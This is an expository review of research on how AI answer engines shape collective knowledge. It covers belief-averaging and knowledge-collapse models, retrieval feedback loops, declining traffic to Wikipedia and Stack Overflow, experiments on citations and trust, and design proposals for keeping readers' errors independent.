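*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI system to the kind of network that Golub and Jackson studied, where people repeatedly average the beliefs of those they listen to. Each person starts with one noisy but unbiased estimate of some quantity. The AI system learns from everyone's beliefs and gives everyone the same answer.

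Let pᵢ(t) be person i's belief in round t and a(t) the system's answer. The system's training data are a weighted average of all beliefs,

m(t) = Σ αᵢ pᵢ(t).

The weights αᵢ add up to 1, and people who write a lot online may have larger ones. The system mixes the new data with its previous answer,

a(t + 1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) m(t),

so a low ρ means that it updates fast. Each person then mixes the system's answer with what they hear from others,

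pᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − βᵢ) Σ Tᵢⱼ pⱼ(t) + βᵢ a(t).

Here βᵢ is how much person i relies on the system, and Tᵢⱼ is the share of their remaining attention that goes to person j.

Everyone eventually reaches the same belief. The learning gap is the distance between that belief and the plain average of everyone's first estimates, which is the best estimate anyone could make from the starting information.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara want to know how many days grass seed takes to sprout. Their first estimates are 9, 11 and 16, which average 12. Ann and Ben each give 50% of their attention to their own view, 40% to each other's and 10% to Cara's. Cara gives 50% to her own and 25% to each of theirs. The system takes 45% of its data from Ann, 45% from Ben and 10% from Cara, and ρ and everyone's β are 0.5. In the first round, people talk only to each other while the system forms its first answer.

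| Round | Ann | Ben | Cara | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | 11 | 16 | – |
| 1 | 10.50 | 10.70 | 13.00 | 10.60 |
| 2 | 10.72 | 10.73 | 11.20 | 10.72 |
| 3 | 10.74 | 10.74 | 10.84 | 10.74 |
| Eventually | 10.75 | 10.75 | 10.75 | 10.75 |

The learning gap is 1.25 days. Without the system, the three would have settled on 11, a gap of 1 day, because Ann and Ben already had more than their share of influence. The system gave them still more. If it had weighted all three people equally, they would have settled on about 11.6, and the gap would have shrunk to 0.4 days.

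### Why fast updating is risky

The designer of a real system doesn't know exactly who talks to whom, or how much each group relies on the system. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore looked for training weights that would narrow the gap across a range of conditions, which they call robust improvement. They studied a majority and a minority whose members talk mostly within their own group, and proved that some range of weights improves learning under all the conditions if the system updates more slowly than a threshold speed. Above that speed, at most a few isolated values might work.

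For example, suppose the majority is twice as large as the minority, and people are 50 times as likely to have a link within their group as outside it. Without AI, the majority's first estimates make up 80% of the final belief, though the majority is 67% of the population. Now add a system that weights everyone equally but keeps 10% of its old answer each round. If the majority gives it half their attention and the minority only 1%, the majority's share of the final belief falls to 28%. The minority hardly changes its mind, so its original view keeps entering the training data while the majority's view shifts. If the system instead keeps 99% of its old answer each round, the majority's share is 63%, close to its share of the population, because the answer still mostly reflects what people thought before they heard it.

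Fast updating isn't always harmful. With Ann, Ben and Cara, equal weights narrow the gap at any speed. The theorem is about what a designer can guarantee without knowing the network.

Acemoglu and colleagues also compared one global system with two local ones. For example, a fishing town might know about tides and a farming town about soil. Each local system learns about its topic only from the town that knows it, and that town relies on the system more than the other town does. Under these assumptions, the local systems narrow the learning gap on both topics compared with having no system. Replacing them with a global system makes learning worse on at least one topic, because the global system must use the same training weights for both, and weights that favour the fishing town on tides also favour it on soil. Real answer engines probably fall between the global and local designs, since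 a search about soil retrieves different pages from a search about tides.

The most important assumption is that no new evidence arrives after the start. Ann, Ben and Cara never sow any seed, although anyone who did could count the days. The results therefore apply best to claims that few people can check for themselves. The model also assumes, as Golub and Jackson's does, that people never learn to discount a bad source. The rounds have no fixed length, so we can't tell whether today's answer engines update faster or slower than the threshold. However, an engine that retrieves new pages every day can respond to its own influence sooner than a model that must be retrained first.

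### Better advice can leave a population knowing less

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how people might stop producing knowledge. In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, which people share, and knowledge of one's own situation. A gardener with a dying lawn, for example, needs to know about grass diseases and about that particular lawn. Someone who digs up a patch and compares it with pictures learns about both, and may post the result where others can use it. But people make this effort to save their own lawns, and any benefit to others is a side effect.

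Now suppose an AI system can diagnose the lawn from a photograph. Using it makes sense for each gardener, who saves effort and still gets good advice. However, people then learn less about grass diseases in general and post less about them. General knowledge also goes out of date, as new diseases and treatments appear. If X is the precision of general knowledge, then

1 / X(next) = 1 / (X(now) + new public learning) + drift.

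The decline can reinforce itself. Examining a lawn closely doesn't help someone who can't recognize any disease, so as general knowledge shrinks, people have even less reason to learn.

Whether knowledge disappears completely depends on the elasticity of effort. This is the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for a little more of it falls by 1%. The critical value is 4, at which a 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by about a third. When X is small, the reward is proportional to the square root of X, so effort is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. The effort needed to keep X steady is proportional to X², and the two powers match when the elasticity is 4. If X halves, the effort needed falls to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, effort falls only to a half, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, it falls to an eighth, so knowledge keeps shrinking.

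| Elasticity of effort | Accuracy of personal advice | General knowledge in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Any | Settles above zero, but lower when advice is better |
| Above 4 | Below a threshold | Survives if there was enough to begin with, otherwise disappears |
| Above 4 | Above the threshold | Disappears however much there was |

Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate the elasticity of effort, so their model shows that collapse is possible, not that it is likely. They expect effort to be less elastic where institutions require people to learn, as medical training does. Under a mild condition, long-run welfare in the model rises with the accuracy of advice up to a point and then falls. The accuracy that maximizes welfare can be uncomfortably close to the threshold. With an elasticity of 5, it approaches 83% of the threshold as people get better at sharing knowledge.

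The model also suggests that some uses of AI are safer than others. Better pooling of general knowledge always raises welfare, because it makes personal effort more useful. An AI Overview about how grass seed germinates mainly pools general knowledge, while a chatbot that diagnoses one particular lawn replaces personal effort. A system that does both still drives general knowledge toward zero as its personal advice improves, unless its pooling improves fast enough. If machines can discover things on their own, as they do in games and formal proofs, general knowledge never falls to zero, but better personal advice still reduces it.

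### Older experts and new generations

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in this model belongs to an identical cohort that learns only for its own benefit. Real populations include older people whose main work is passing on what they know, and they still have reason to do this when novices get better advice. Robbins points out that even a few such people would keep general knowledge above zero, just as discoveries by machines would.

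This is a good objection to the model's most extreme result but a weaker one to the rest of the model, because knowledge can fall a long way without reaching zero. Experts also start as beginners, so if fewer young people struggle with hard problems, the next generation of experts may have less to pass on.

Generations also matter in an earlier model from Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024). Peterson simulated 25 people who could pay full price to learn from the whole range of knowledge, pay less for an AI version that left out unusual ideas, or not learn at all. Their latest contributions made up public knowledge. When the AI version was 20% cheaper, public knowledge ended up 2.3 times as far from the truth as without a discount.

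The loss kept growing only when new generations assumed that existing public knowledge covered everything. Without such generations, unusual ideas became rarer, but the narrowing eventually stopped. People who quickly noticed that rare knowledge had become more valuable also went back to looking for it. The effect was small if the AI left out only the most extreme ideas. Real answer engines may be closer to this milder case, since Kirsten and colleagues found that they cover nearly as many topics as ranked lists do.

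### Models that retrieve their own answers

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) tested what happens when a model retrieves articles based on its own answers. They started with 1,019 questions and the web pages that ChatGPT or AI Overviews had cited in answering them. In each round, a model answered a question ten times from these sources. The researchers then had it expand one of the answers, or in one design all ten, into online articles. They added these articles to the sources or replaced existing sources with them, and the model answered again.

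The researchers ran 1,528 simulations using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and 79.6% ended in what they call collapse. For questions that compare named things, collapse means that all ten answers contained exactly the same names. For more open questions, it means that every pair of answers they checked meant essentially the same thing. When they asked for the best streamers on the video site Twitch, the first ten answers differed. After five rounds, every streamer appeared in all ten answers or in none. One who started in half of the answers was now in all of them, and another who started in many was in none. Repeating the simulation produced a different final list, so the result depended partly on luck.

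Druck and Smith work for Graphite, a marketing agency that advises companies on search. Its clients may want more help if they fear their products will drop out of AI answers. The version of *AI Search Collapse* on Graphite's website links to the raw data, so other researchers can check the results.

The models cited articles based on their own answers 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for other AI-written pages and 7.4% for pages written by people. Some of this preference was reasonable, because these articles answered the question more directly. But even among sources with top marks for directness, organization and relevance, the models cited their own articles almost three times as often as other sources.

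In the most realistic design, a search tool chose passages from a growing pool of sources, and 73.9% of 742 comparison questions still collapsed. But nobody else published anything in the meantime, whereas people on the real web would keep writing about the same topics. Before the researchers added anything, only 7% of those questions had collapsed, even though an AI detector classified about two-fifths of ChatGPT's original sources as AI-written. AI-written pages had therefore not yet made most answers identical. The study also left out factual questions with one right answer, so it is evidence about lost diversity but not about shared error.

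Academic studies have also found AI-written text dominating search results, with less effect on accuracy. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) took 1,000 queries with ten web pages each and added up to 20 AI-written articles per query. When these articles made up 67% of the pool, they filled about 80% of the top ten results. Answers based on the results were right 68% of the time without the added articles and 68% or 70% of the time with them, depending on the ranking method.

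Accuracy held up partly because the AI-written articles were correct more often than the original pages (67% versus 52%). But each article blended the original pages, so ten of them gave a reader much less independent evidence than ten separate sources would. Yu and colleagues also tested articles with deliberately false details. With keyword-based ranking, these articles made up 19% of the top ten results by the end, and accuracy fell to 66%. Ranking by a language model kept nearly all of them out of the top ten.

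None of the added articles drew on earlier AI answers, so the experiment covers one step of the feedback, not repeated rounds. *Spiral of Silence* (2024) simulated ten rounds and found that AI-written text increasingly displaced human text from the top five results. Retrieval also became generally less accurate, even when better models were added in later rounds.

### Visits and edits to Wikipedia

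To measure whether answer engines draw people away from their sources, researchers have to separate the engines' effect from other changes over time. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, did this by comparing English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in German and French. Google made AI Overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024 but did not start to do so in the European Union until 2025.

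For about 500,000 articles that exist in both English and German, average monthly visits from search engines were lower from May to December 2024 than in the five months before, by 15.7% for the English versions and 10.8% for the German versions. That leaves a relative decline of about 5.5% in visits to the English versions that AI Overviews could explain. The comparison with French gave 4.8%. Together, these estimates imply about 100 million fewer visits a month.

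The effect on readers who saw AI Overviews was probably larger, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If all the lost visits were American, visits from there fell by about 13%. The estimate assumes that traffic to the language editions would otherwise have followed similar trends. It is no longer clearly different from zero if those trends drifted apart after the launch by more than about 40% of the largest change before it. A decline is still consistent with the experimental finding that AI Overviews reduce clicks.

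So far, there is good evidence that people are reading Wikipedia less, but not that they are writing less for it. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite earlier research suggesting that a larger audience encourages people to contribute, but they did not measure edits. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) reports that articles similar to ChatGPT's output lost views compared with articles that were not. There were signs that the similar articles also received fewer edits, especially if they were new, but that evidence was inconclusive. Acemoglu and colleagues nevertheless cite this work as evidence that people are both reading and writing less on Wikipedia.

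### Questions on Stack Overflow and Reddit

Contributions have fallen most obviously on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) reports that new questions fell 76.5%, from 108,563 in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, to 25,566 in December 2024. It says AI sped up a decline that also had other causes, and cites the site's decision to lay off 28% of its staff. The layoffs are weak evidence of an earlier decline because they came almost a year after ChatGPT's launch.

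Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, collected earlier estimates of ChatGPT's effect and added their own.

| Where people asked for help | Compared with | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | Other websites | −25% |
| Stack Overflow | Other activity on Stack Overflow | −14% |
| 17 Reddit advice communities | The same communities a year earlier | −8.3% |
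| Reddit developer communities | The same communities a year earlier | No decline |
| 26 Reddit information communities | 90 Reddit hobby communities in the same months | +5.1% |

The last row shows their own result. Hobby communities make a useful comparison because people mostly post projects and photographs there, which a chatbot can't replace. The data rule out a fall of more than 3.4% in the information communities. AI-written posts could have hidden a fall in human-written posts, but according to detection software they had not increased enough to hide even the 8.3% decline.

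Ibrahim and Zaki also ran the same analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. They often found "effects" as large as the published ones, because different kinds of community were already growing or shrinking at different rates. Communities for idle curiosity, such as those that identify strange objects, had already been shrinking by about 18% a year. The 18.3% fall in their posts after ChatGPT's launch, compared with hobby communities, is therefore not strong evidence that ChatGPT caused the decline.

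This is a good reason to distrust small estimates, but Stack Overflow's decline is probably too large to dismiss for this reason. A steady fall of 18% a year would remove about a third of questions in two years, far less than the three-quarters that Stack Overflow lost. The +5.1% for Reddit also covers only the first six months after ChatGPT's launch, when far fewer people used such tools and AI Overviews did not exist. Ibrahim and Zaki's second comparison runs to 2024–25, but by then AI Overviews and Google's licensing deal with Reddit could also have changed how much people posted.

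The kinds of question that disappeared also suggest that AI contributed to the decline. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) covers Stack Overflow questions from 2020 to 2025. Almost all of the decline in easy questions was in topics the site already covered well, where a language model should be most useful. Advanced questions became more common regardless of how well the site covered the topic. Programmers could also be asking fewer easy questions because they are more likely to find an existing answer on a well-covered topic, but that was already true before ChatGPT.

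If most of the missing questions already had answers, the loss of new knowledge is smaller than the loss of questions. Robbins's older experts may also be one reason harder questions survive. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) summarizes research in which newer users accounted for most of the decline while experienced contributors stayed active. That is reassuring for now, but experienced contributors normally start as newer users, so there may be fewer of them in the future.

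### News sites

A publisher that loses readers to answer engines might respond by blocking the programs that collect text for AI companies. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that news publishers that did this lost about 7% of their traffic within six weeks. The drop appears in three separate sources of traffic data, including one based on a panel of human users, so it isn't just missing visits from automated programs. The drop doesn't measure how much traffic AI answers take from news sites. But if blocking caused it, publishers have a reason to keep supplying text even when they get little in return.

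Answer engines can also send readers to a source. Ibrahim and Zaki cite a study in which AI Overviews raised the number of comments in affected Reddit communities by 12%, with no detectable change in posts. AI Overviews cite Reddit often, so people may find discussions there that they would otherwise have missed.

In the autumn of 2024, before launching AI search to the public, the Washington Post ran a randomized experiment with 37,561 readers who used its website's search. Some saw only ordinary results, and others also saw an AI answer above the results that cited up to five of the newspaper's articles. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports that AI search "diversifies collective attention". Critics of a single shared answer would expect the opposite, at least for what people read. But every link led to another Washington Post article, so the newspaper kept its readers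 whichever one they chose. Google's answers can leave a newspaper with no visit, and none of these studies measured whether publishers then produce less news.

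## Ways of building answers that keep readers' errors apart

The Washington Post's AI answers spread readers' attention over more articles, which suggests that the effects of a synthesized answer depend partly on its design. Aral and colleagues share this view. They expect AI search to stay and propose changes such as linking every claim to its supporting passage, marking claims on which reputable sources disagree, and setting quotas for varied sources. They also call for randomized experiments on these features, because the evidence so far is mostly indirect. Some designs might reduce the number of readers who are wrong but leave those who are still wrong making the same mistake.

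### A citation for every claim

Citing a passage for each claim could improve accuracy, because a reader who opens the passage may catch an error. It could also speed up correction. If an AI Overview misreported a park's rules, for example, the park's staff could see which page the mistake came from.

But citations also reassure people who never open them. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed replies taken from AI Overviews to 4,927 American adults. The replies covered nine subjects, including gun control and adult vaccines. Adding references increased people's trust in the replies and their willingness to share them, and broken or invented references worked as well as valid ones. The effect was larger among people without a college degree. Li and Aral measured trust, so they can't say how many people would adopt a wrong answer.

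People may notice bad citations a little when they ask their own questions. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people question a chatbot and attached zero, one or five citations to its replies. Some citations were random links from other people's questions, and these still raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. People checked the citations on fewer than 10% of the replies that had any.

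In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard questions with two possible answers, along with replies from a fictional chatbot, and measured whether they adopted its answers. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, adding real, relevant sources cut the share of people who agreed with it from 78% to 68%. When the reply also explained itself, as AI Overviews usually do, sources cut the share from 83% to 77%. Sources also made people somewhat more likely to accept right answers. Good citations therefore seem to help, even though 189 of the 308 people never opened one. With sources, people spent about half a minute longer on each wrong answer that had no explanation.

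This would do little to keep errors apart. Suppose again that an engine gives everyone the same wrong answer on 9% of questions and nobody makes any other mistakes. If the share who adopt the wrong answer falls from 78% to 68%, the majority is still wrong whenever the engine is. The error correlation falls from 0.76 to 0.66, so a large population is worth 1.5 independent judgments instead of 1.3.

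Aral and colleagues also suggest a "two-click rule", under which people would open at least two primary sources before making an important decision about health, money or the law. That could help more, but only 45 of the 308 people in the experiment opened a source every time they could.

### Marks on contested claims

Marking contested claims helps readers see which ones to check. Aral and colleagues say that such marks and confidence highlighting have both been shown to reduce overreliance, but the experiment they cite, the SUV experiment, tested only highlighting. The two methods can flag different claims, because a model may be confident about a claim on which its sources disagree.

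Highlighting uncertain passages can also make people doubt correct answers. In Li and Aral's experiment, it lowered trust in the reply even when other passages were highlighted as certain.

A mark showing that sources disagree needs a strict definition of disagreement to be useful. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) counts a conflict as substantive if sources contradict each other on a core fact, give significantly different key figures or reach opposing conclusions. It doesn't count extra detail or different wording.

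Suppose an engine is right on 91 of 100 yes-or-no questions and everyone believes it. It then starts marking 20 of its answers as contested, including six of the nine wrong ones. Readers who see a mark look into the question themselves and are right 70% of the time. Average accuracy stays at 91%, because readers become more accurate on the six wrong answers and less accurate on the 14 correct ones. But the majority is wrong on three questions instead of nine, and the correlation between readers' errors falls from 1 to about 0.49.

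With these numbers, the marks reduce average accuracy if fewer than 30% of them fall on wrong answers. The benefit to the majority also depends on readers judging separately, because if they all open the same misleading page, they will be wrong together again.

### Setting out the disagreement

An answer could go further and describe what each side claims. In *Search Engines in the AI Era*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025) watched 21 people with technical expertise use Google and one of three answer engines. Nineteen complained that answers to debate questions lacked a range of views. The engines often took the side that the question implied, even when the cited pages gave both sides. Venkit and colleagues recommend balanced answers.

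In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people saw mock search results pages on publicly debated issues. Those who saw a one-sided AI summary moved toward its position, compared with people who saw no summary. If millions read the same one-sided summary, their views could become less diverse, though the experiment doesn't show that a balanced summary would prevent this.

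Describing the disagreement could also speed up correction. In the earlier model, the first report of an error came after an average of 10,000 readers, mainly because so few of them saw contrary evidence. If the answer included the contrary claim, every reader would see it. Even if only a tenth of them then recognized the error, instead of half, the first report would come after an average of 1,000 readers.

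It is less clear whether people use the disagreement they see. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, some wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with such answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. But *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which studied AI advice drawn from several kinds of data, found that revealing a conflict between parts of the advice had no effect on what people did.

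The main objection is false balance. An answer would mislead readers about a settled question if it gave half its space to the climate-denying blogs that relied on a single blog about polar bears. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) therefore recommends treating conflicts differently depending on their type. An answer should summarize opposing opinions or research findings neutrally, but if one source is out of date, it should prefer the newer one. Misinformation is a separate category. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) gives an example of a response that goes wrong by trying to reconcile its sources when one of them is incorrect.

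Sorting conflicts this way reduces false balance, but the engine still has to determine which questions are settled. In 1960, a well-designed engine might have left out the theory that bacteria cause ulcers, and everyone who asked it about ulcers would have missed that theory.

### Quotas for varied sources

Aral and colleagues propose quotas that would stop answers from relying on the same few websites. They also want regulators to consider a "link-out floor", a minimum number of varied links that answers about public health, civic information and emergencies would have to show prominently.

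A quota changes the diversity of sources, but it lowers error correlation only if the sources are independent. Twelve of the 21 people in Venkit and colleagues' study noticed answers citing the same or nearly the same content as if it came from separate sources. An engine could fill a quota of ten websites with ten copies of one press release. A better quota would count separate origins, though these are much harder to identify than separate websites.

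Quotas can also reduce accuracy. If three independent websites are each right 80% of the time, their majority answer is right 89.6% of the time. An engine that relies on one website that is right 95% of the time would therefore become less accurate by switching to those three. None of these studies tested whether quotas make readers' errors less alike.

### A second company's answer

Readers can get a second opinion from another system without any change to the first. Models often differ. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, 2026), five leading models disagreed on 67% of 1,000 claims. But they also share errors. Suppose two systems are each right on 85% of yes-or-no questions, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, the average between small model families in an earlier study. When the first is wrong, the second is also wrong 49% of the time, so asking it exposes only about half of the first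 system's errors. If their errors were independent, it would expose 85%. In either case, the reader can't tell from a disagreement alone which system is right.

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 260 people make predictions, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, before and after getting advice from one, three or five simple AI models that were each right 70% of the time. On the income task, people with three advisers were right 73.7% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with one. Three advisers also helped on a task about dating but not clearly on one about reoffending. Five advisers brought no further benefit.

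Whether the advisers agreed strongly affected whether people changed their answers. On the income task, people who started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time when all three advisers were wrong, but 60% of the time when one of the three dissented. Dissent also made people less willing to accept good advice. Those who started with the wrong answer switched 90% of the time when all three advisers were right, but 46% of the time when only two were.

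Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, but perhaps only because they were better at the task anyway. Second opinions also take time. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), which covered baby care and pregnancy, found AI Overviews that contradicted the featured snippet on the same page. It warns that readers may have to search again and put off an urgent decision. But readers who notice the contradiction also learn that at least one answer is wrong.

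### Training systems to fail on different cases

Second opinions would be more useful if systems made different mistakes. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether one dataset can produce several accurate predictors that rarely all fail on the same case. A loan applicant wrongly rejected by one bank can try another, but that won't help if every bank's model makes the same mistake.

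The predictors in this work give yes-or-no answers. Let q be the chance that a single trained predictor is wrong about a particular case. If k predictors each learn from separate data, the chance that all of them are wrong about it is qᵏ. The aim is to get close to qᵏ when the predictors share data, while keeping each one accurate overall.

Sometimes that is impossible because the data lack the necessary information. Suppose one patient in 10,000 has a rare disease and several models learn from the same 10,000 records. There is a 37% chance that no record includes the disease, in which case all the models may miss it. Lowering that chance to 1% takes about 46,000 records, and each further tenfold reduction takes another 23,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any training method needs an amount of data that grows at least in proportion to log(1/γ) to lower the chance of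 joint failure to γ.

Other errors come from random choices made during training, and repeating the training on the same data can then help. Cohen and colleagues prove this for methods that are "replicable" on each case. This means that if the random choices stay fixed and the data change, the prediction stays the same with probability at least 1 − ρ. Such stability sounds like the opposite of diversity. But if the data hardly affect the prediction, errors depend mainly on the random choices, and a new run makes new ones. When q is below one half, the chance that k runs on the same data are all wrong is at most

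(2q + √ρ)ᵏ,

for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible datasets. With q at 5%, ρ at 1% and three runs, the limit is 0.8%, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets.

Replicable methods need a lot of extra data, so Cohen and colleagues usually prefer to split the data between the predictors. Each predictor then learns from less data and may be less accurate. Even so, two predictors trained on separate halves may fail together less often than one trained on all the data fails.

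The theorems cover yes-or-no predictors, so they apply to answer engines only by analogy. The risk they show from missing information probably carries over, because companies train on much of the same public web. Sharing a base model adds another risk. Suppose that, on some question, systems built on a tenth of possible base models are always wrong and systems built on the rest are wrong 5.6% of the time, for an average error rate of 15%. Three systems built on separate base models would all be wrong 0.3% of the time, but three built on the same one would all be wrong 10% of the time. The separate local systems in Acemoglu and colleagues' model avoid some of this sharing by learning from different people.

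### Different answers for different readers

An operator with several systems could deliberately give different readers different answers. Suppose three systems are each right on 85% of yes-or-no questions, the operator assigns each of 1,000 readers to one at random, and everyone believes the answer they get. An average of 150 readers are wrong per question, the same as if they all used one system, but using three systems changes how often readers are wrong together.

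| Readers who are wrong | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.4 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% of questions | 70.8% | 85% |
| About a third | 32.5% | 19.5% | 0% |
| About two-thirds | 5.7% | 3.4% | 0% |
| All | 0.3% | 6.2% | 15% |

The chance that all 1,000 are wrong is 0.15³, or about 0.3%, if the systems' errors are independent, and 15% if they are identical. The middle column assumes that the systems are always right or wrong together on 40% of questions and err independently on the rest. The majority is wrong on 6.1% of questions with independent errors, 9.6% in the middle case and 15% with identical errors.

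The hospital in the earlier example can handle 300 needless visits. With one system, it is overloaded on 15% of questions, by 700 visits each time, for an average of 105 per question. With three independent systems, it is overloaded on about 39% of questions, but the average falls to 34 because most of the overloads are small.

Random assignment lowers accuracy unless the systems are equally good. If one is right 91% of the time and the other two 85%, spreading 1,000 readers evenly over all three leaves 130 wrong on an average question, compared with 90 if everyone used the best one. It also treats readers unequally, since two people with the same symptom might get opposite advice by chance. Assigning a new system at random for each question would stop the same people from always getting the worst one, but it wouldn't help someone who got bad advice about a serious illness.

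The operator could instead compare the three answers and give everyone the majority answer. With three independent systems that are each right 85% of the time, the majority answer would be right 93.9% of the time, so an average of 61 readers would be wrong per question instead of 150. All 1,000 would be wrong together on 6.1% of questions, far more often than with random assignment, but the hospital's average overload would be only slightly higher, at 43 visits. For most searches, then, comparing the answers of systems that fail on different cases would probably do more good than assigning each system a third of the readers.
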